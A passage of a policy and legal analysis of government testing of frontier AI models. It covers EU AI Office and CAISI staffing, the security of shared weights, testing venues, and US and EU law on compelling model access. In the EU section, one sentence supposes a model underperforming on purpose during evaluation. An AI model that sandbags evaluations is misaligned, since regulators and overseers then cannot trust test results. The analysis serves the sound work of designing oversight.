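In Europe, press reports before enforcement began described a unit of 36 people, or 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Official figures are slightly higher. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI safety team had 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff. Virkkunen had earlier put the figure at over 40, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

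So the safety unit has about enough people for the three teams in the example, but its staff also have to assess companies' documents and follow up incidents. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have fewer than 80 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

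The AI Office can get outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, to advise on subjects including model testing. Since the AI Act doesn't require routine tests, the office can also concentrate on a few models. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies building the most capable models.

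Money alone may not solve the staffing problem. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that even with $100 million a year, CAISI would be limited less by computing power than by the cost of experts and classified computer systems. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, but AI companies can pay specialists more than the government can. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes similar difficulties in Brussels. The office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal.

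CAISI also has less independence than a larger budget would suggest. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might bring CAISI more influence and money, but it could also make the agency's findings easier to suppress.

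### The risks of handing over a model

If a government laboratory holds a copy of a model's weights, thieves have another place to steal them from. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. An intelligence agency might do better, but a second copy adds risk even if it is safer than the first. If the yearly chance of theft is 5 per cent at the developer and 2 per cent at the laboratory, and the two are independent, the yearly chance that someone steals at least one copy is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or about 6.9 per cent. The government's copy might also lack safeguards, which would make it more useful to a thief.

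Testers may also learn trade secrets, such as how a developer trained its model or what it plans to release next. They could leak these by accident or take them to a rival. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks CAISI will almost unavoidably have to hire people from the leading developers, because few others have the expertise. It recommends rules to keep staff off cases where they have a conflict of interest, and waiting periods before they can move to certain jobs.

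Governments could use what they learn from evaluations for their own hacking. The NSA protects American systems but also spies on foreign ones. If a cyber evaluation revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency would have a reason to exploit the flaw instead of telling the company that could fix it. It might also want to keep using a version of the model without safeguards after the test.

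A law could forbid any use of a submitted model except evaluation, keep testers separate from hacking teams, and require officials to report software flaws and delete the model by set dates. These limits would be hard to enforce if all the work were classified, so an inspector outside the agency would need access to the records. Foreign developers would have particular reason to insist on this, since an intelligence agency might regard their customers as targets.

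### Where should the testing happen?

A government doesn't always need its own copy of a model to test it. Choosing where to test involves a trade-off between protecting the developer's secrets and protecting the government's.

| | Developer's premises | Secured API | Government computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The developer | The developer | The developer and the government |
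| What can testers examine? | Potentially everything, including internal records | Answers, plus any internals the interface exposes | The whole model, if the developer supplies the software to run it |
| Can the developer see the questions? | Yes, unless testers control the logs | Yes, unless the system hides them | No, if the government controls the system |
| Main difficulty | Staying independent of the developer | Confirming which model is answering | Building and securing the computers |

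Testing on the developer's premises lets officials examine the model closely without moving the weights. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Lena supports access but thinks officials also need to see the judgements behind a company's safety claims, such as when to stop testing. Working alongside staff would make it easier to ask about those judgements. It could also make evaluators too sympathetic to the company, so agencies would need to rotate them.

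A secured API is cheaper and quicker, and suits screening and routine re-tests. Its main weakness is that the developer controls the computer running the model. The developer could log the test questions and train its next model on them, or supply a different version from the one it plans to release. Officials could require a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and occasionally visit to check that it matched the model in use.

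Government computers offer the best protection for classified questions about weapons or hacking methods, but they must be powerful enough to run a frontier model and secure enough to guard it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded CAISI with its own high-security computing. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year. OpenAI's blueprint suggests that CAISI could instead use other agencies' classified systems or rent secure ones from commercial providers. That could reduce building costs, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI's staff would still need security clearances and a way to receive other agencies' secret data.

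Most tests don't need classified information, so officials could run them through a secured API and visit the developer when they needed to inspect the model's internals or the company's records. They could copy the weights to government computers only for the few tests that would reveal state secrets, and delete the copies as soon as those tests ended.

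## Can a government lawfully compel access to a model?

No American or EU court appears to have ruled on a law that makes a developer submit an AI model for testing. Lawyers have to predict the answer from cases about pesticides, hotel registers, junkyards and encryption software. These cases suggest that a legislature can probably compel access if it grants the power clearly, keeps what officials learn confidential and lets the company object. A requirement to get approval before release is more vulnerable to legal challenge in the United States, because it may restrict speech.

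### Has Congress granted the power?

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Mark and Scher are certain that an approval rule for AI would count as a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. The law that created NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lets NIST set voluntary standards but not punish companies that ignore them.

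Among existing laws, the Defense Production Act gives the government its best argument for compelling access. It lets officials gather information from companies, including by inspecting their "books, records and properties". A government lawyer could argue that a model is company property and that testing it is a form of inspection. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) reply that Congress meant this power to help officials find weak points in supply chains needed for war. They think the emergency economic powers law and the Communications Act would have to be stretched even further.

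Mark and Scher concede that the Defense Production Act might support a duty to report large training runs, but not a restriction on release, because the act is meant to increase supplies. Biden used the act to require reporting, but Trump revoked his order before anyone challenged it in court, so no judge has ruled on either view. Export controls gave Commerce a "plausible" basis for suspending Fable 5, but they restrict transfers to foreigners and don't entitle officials to test models.

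A new statute that expressly granted the power would remove most of this objection. The agency would still have to write detailed rules. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a major draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. These steps could take up to eight months, not counting the drafting. Congress could exempt the agency from some of them.

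### Are weights or outputs speech?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would endanger national security. Castro considers AI models information products, closer to publications than to medicines, and argues that the United States has long rejected requiring government approval for publications.

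Courts have accepted part of this argument for software. In *Bernstein* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that licensing rules for encryption source code were a prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case but never issued another. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Second Circuit agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

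None of these cases concerned model weights. Mark and Scher predict that courts will protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are machine instructions that nobody can read as an argument. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

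Courts haven't settled whether a model's outputs are speech. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida wrote that a chatbot company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) objects that if outputs have no protection, the government could dictate what models say. Users may also have a right to receive outputs. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive propaganda by post, even though its authors were abroad.

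TechFreedom's objection is strongest against a law that controls a model's political answers and weaker against a test of whether an agent can break into a network. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit let a regulator require the seller of trading software to register, because customers were supposed to follow the software's signals mechanically. An agent that carries out commands is more like that software than like a newspaper, though no court has yet made the comparison for a frontier model.

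### Could an approval law survive?

If the First Amendment applies, the standard a testing law must meet depends largely on whether judges see a safety test as regulating content. A law that singles out certain content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a much harder standard to meet than the moderate one for laws that regulate conduct regardless of what anyone says. The harder standard might apply to safety tests, because checking whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon means examining the content of its answers.

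Mark and Scher think a narrow law could still survive a court challenge. They point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. They are less confident about a law aimed at loss of control, because a judge might find that danger too speculative.

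An approval law's procedures also affect whether it is constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove that the law did not protect the film. An approval law with published standards, short deadlines and a judge's decision would follow that approach. Anthropic's draft bill comes close, because only a federal judge could suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders would be harder to defend, although developers could bring constitutional claims immediately. A compulsory version of the unpublished American framework would be even harder to defend, because developers couldn't know what standard they had to meet.

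A duty to give access restricts speech much less if the developer can release the model whatever officials conclude. However, a developer that has to wait 30 days for the test could argue that the wait is a temporary prior restraint. A regulator can avoid that argument by testing models that are already on sale.

### When a law requires a report

Making a company write something can also violate the First Amendment. The leading AI case is *xAI v. Bonta*, in which Elon Musk's AI company is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts choose among three standards:

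- the strictest for most compelled speech, which few laws survive;
- an intermediate one for commercial speech, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary; and
- a lenient one for factual, uncontroversial disclosures about products or services.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal applied the intermediate standard and refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on its speech claim. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical of xAI (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

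The same court had just ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that a divided panel let the state require companies to report their direct emissions and the energy they buy. The panel found that a duty to report climate-related financial risks was probably unconstitutional because companies would have to make subjective predictions. The decision is preliminary, and either side could appeal further.

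The distinction between facts and predictions could cause trouble for frontier AI laws. The catastrophic-risk assessments that SB 53 requires are predictions, unlike a score on a hacking test, which is a fact. Sending the assessments to officials in confidence may not solve the problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on risks to children, even though the reports would have gone to the state, not the public.

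The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting transparency, argues that companies control what the public knows about their systems and that disclosure helps people make informed choices. Courts may accept this argument for requiring disclosure of many facts about a model. In a government test, however, officials form their own opinion of the model instead of making the developer write one. On this point, a duty to give access may be easier to defend than a duty to publish a risk assessment.

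### Does a test need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Officials are probably conducting a search if they copy weights from a company's servers or read its internal logs, but probably not if they buy access to a public model. The Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Macon* (1985) that police officers did not conduct a search when they entered a bookshop and bought magazines.

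The government's strongest precedent for compulsory inspection is *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed police to inspect a vehicle junkyard without a warrant, reasoning that the owner of a closely regulated business has less expectation of privacy. Such inspections must serve a substantial interest, warrantless entry must be necessary, and the statute must give owners notice and limit officials' discretion over their time, place and scope.

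Developers would rely on *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Hotels in the city had to show their guest registers to police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

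Frontier AI has no long history of regulation, which favours the developers. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, the Supreme Court said that the age of a regulatory scheme couldn't be the only test for allowing warrantless inspections, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. The government would make the same argument about AI.

Congress could avoid much of this dispute by letting a developer object to an administrative judge before it hands anything over. Courts have allowed warrantless inspections of junkyards partly because stolen parts can disappear quickly, so inspectors need to arrive unannounced. A model evaluation takes weeks of preparation, so allowing a few days for an objection would add little delay. If officials suspect that a company is deleting records after an incident, surprise matters more, and they could ask a judge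 for a warrant without telling the company.

### Does the government have to pay for secrets?

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides so it could sell them, and the agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and publish some of it.

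The result depended on what the law guaranteed when a company submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed confidentiality, so using or publishing that data could be a taking. Companies that submitted data after the law changed knew what the agency might do with it and had no such claim. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek payment afterwards but could not stop the agency.

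*Monsanto* therefore supports a law that makes evaluation a condition of selling a powerful model, provided the law explains in advance how officials will use what they learn. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) also supports such a law. The Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms was a taking, but distinguished health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a licence.

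The developer's best reply is that permission to sell an ordinary product isn't a benefit the government can grant in exchange for property. The Court took a similar view of selling raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), though it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public. A confidential test is less intrusive than publication because a secret keeps most of its value if it stays within the laboratory.

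xAI has also made a takings claim against AB 2013, arguing that Goodwin (2026) describes as central to its case: the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Judge Bernal found the claim unlikely to succeed because xAI had described its secrets too generally, though he accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be secrets, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that AB 2013 also covers systems released before the law existed, whose developers had no warning. A testing law that applied only to future models would give them less to complain about.

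The table compares the three kinds of duty. The entries are predictions based on the cases above.

| | Report | Give access | Obtain approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power from Congress | Existing law might support some reports | New statute almost certainly necessary | New statute necessary, in clear terms |
| Speech | Facts are safer than predictions of risk | Low risk, unless release must wait | Highest risk; needs clear standards and quick review by a judge |
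| Search | Company needs a chance to object to demands for records | Warrant or prior review, unless courts treat AI as closely regulated | Applying may imply consent to relevant tests, but not to unlimited searches |
| Trade secrets | Publication could require payment | Confidential testing probably doesn't | Probably a valid condition if the law explains how officials will use the data |

### What limits the European Commission?

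The EU's AI Act expressly lets the Commission demand access to models, which meets the American test for regulatory authority. A developer would instead challenge how the Commission used that power. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, but the law can limit both if the limits are proportionate. To be proportionate, a measure must help achieve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden that outweighs its benefit.

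If the Commission wanted to know whether ordinary users could bypass a model's filters, API access would probably be enough, and the developer would have grounds to challenge a demand for the weights. If the Commission suspected the model of underperforming on purpose, it would have a better case for examining the internals. Even then, the developer could offer an inspection on its own servers as a less intrusive alternative to handing over a copy.

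In the EU, a company can't refuse to give regulators information solely because it is a trade secret. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. Provisions such as Article 78 of the AI Act limit what officials can do with those secrets. In formal proceedings, the European Commission can treat information as non-confidential if a company fails to mark and justify its secrets as asked. If the Commission wants to disclose information that a company claims is secret, the company has one week to object. The Commission must then give a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information, which gives the company a little time to go to court.

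Companies also have a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents even if they helped to prove an infringement, but could not make a company give answers that admitted one. By analogy, the Commission could demand OpenAI's test logs, but probably couldn't make it explain why it had broken Article 55. Testing the model wouldn't require an admission. No EU court has yet applied *Orkem* to the AI Act.

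A developer can challenge an access decision before the General Court, normally within two months, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision, so the developer has to ask a judge for interim relief and show that waiting for a ruling would cause serious and irreparable harm. In 2020, the General Court's president partly suspended a Commission demand for Facebook documents until the two sides could review sensitive personal material in a virtual data room. A judge could impose similar controls on access to model weights. The court can also change the amount of a fine under the AI Act.

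### Do trade agreements protect source code?

Several trade agreements limit governments' power to demand foreign companies' source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars its members from requiring access to source code, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of selling the software. But regulators can demand either for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, if they guard against unauthorised disclosure.

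That exception fits access on demand well but routine approval less well. A rule requiring every developer to submit source code before launch is a condition of sale, and a government might struggle to show that each submission is a "specific" examination. It could defend the rule under the agreement's broader exceptions for health and national security, or leave source code out of routine submissions.

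The exceptions vary by agreement. The one between the EU and the UK allows demands by courts, competition authorities and online safety regulators, among others. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might not fit any of those categories, in which case it would need the agreement's general or security exceptions. The Trans-Pacific agreement, which the UK joined in 2024, protects mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure, and has no exception for regulators as clear as the one in USMCA. The EU and the United States have no free trade agreement, so American developers can't use such a clause against the AI Act.

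Weights probably fall outside these clauses, because nobody writes or reads them as people do source code. USMCA covers only algorithms expressed in source code, which describes a training program better than the finished weights. A developer could still argue that the weights contain the real algorithm, because they determine how the model responds, and no trade panel appears to have decided the point. These agreements shouldn't prevent most tests, because querying a model through an API doesn't require the developer to hand over source code or weights. Governments, not companies, would normally bring a dispute over these clauses.

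### When two countries' laws conflict

An American developer could face an EU order to provide its weights and an American order not to export them. Refusing the European Commission could bring a large fine, while wilfully breaching American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Whether compelled access conflicts with US export rules could depend on the form of access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology under those rules. Inviting European testers to California wouldn't avoid the rules, because they also apply to foreign nationals inside the United States. A user who sends prompts over the internet sees only the answers, and the essay considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that a release.

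Commerce may argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June 2026 challenged the idea that online access is an export, but Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models a week later, so the court may never rule on the question.

The United States has no standing export category for model weights, because the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have created one. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to China and doesn't publish them. A European regulator might therefore have to judge a company's excuse for withholding access without seeing the order behind it. Secrecy rules could cause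 a similar problem if the European Commission asked a developer for results from a classified American test.

Chinese developers could face the same dilemma. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese company might therefore need Beijing's permission to comply with an American or European demand for unreleased weights.

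A foreign law against disclosure doesn't automatically excuse a company's refusal to disclose. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not prevent American courts from demanding it. But in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Court overturned the dismissal of a Swiss company's lawsuit because the company had tried in good faith to produce records that Swiss law protected. Both cases concerned evidence for a trial, not regulatory testing.

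EU courts haven't decided whether an American export order would excuse a developer from complying with the AI Act. Fining a developer for not doing something that another country treats as a crime would be hard to call proportionate, especially if the developer had applied for a licence and disclosed the conflict. But the Commission wouldn't have to leave a dangerous model on sale just because its developer couldn't legally submit it. The developer might then have to withdraw from Europe or persuade the US government to allow the test. The US Commerce Department could reduce this problem by exempting allied governments' testers from future controls, much as it exempted named organisations that used Mythos 5.
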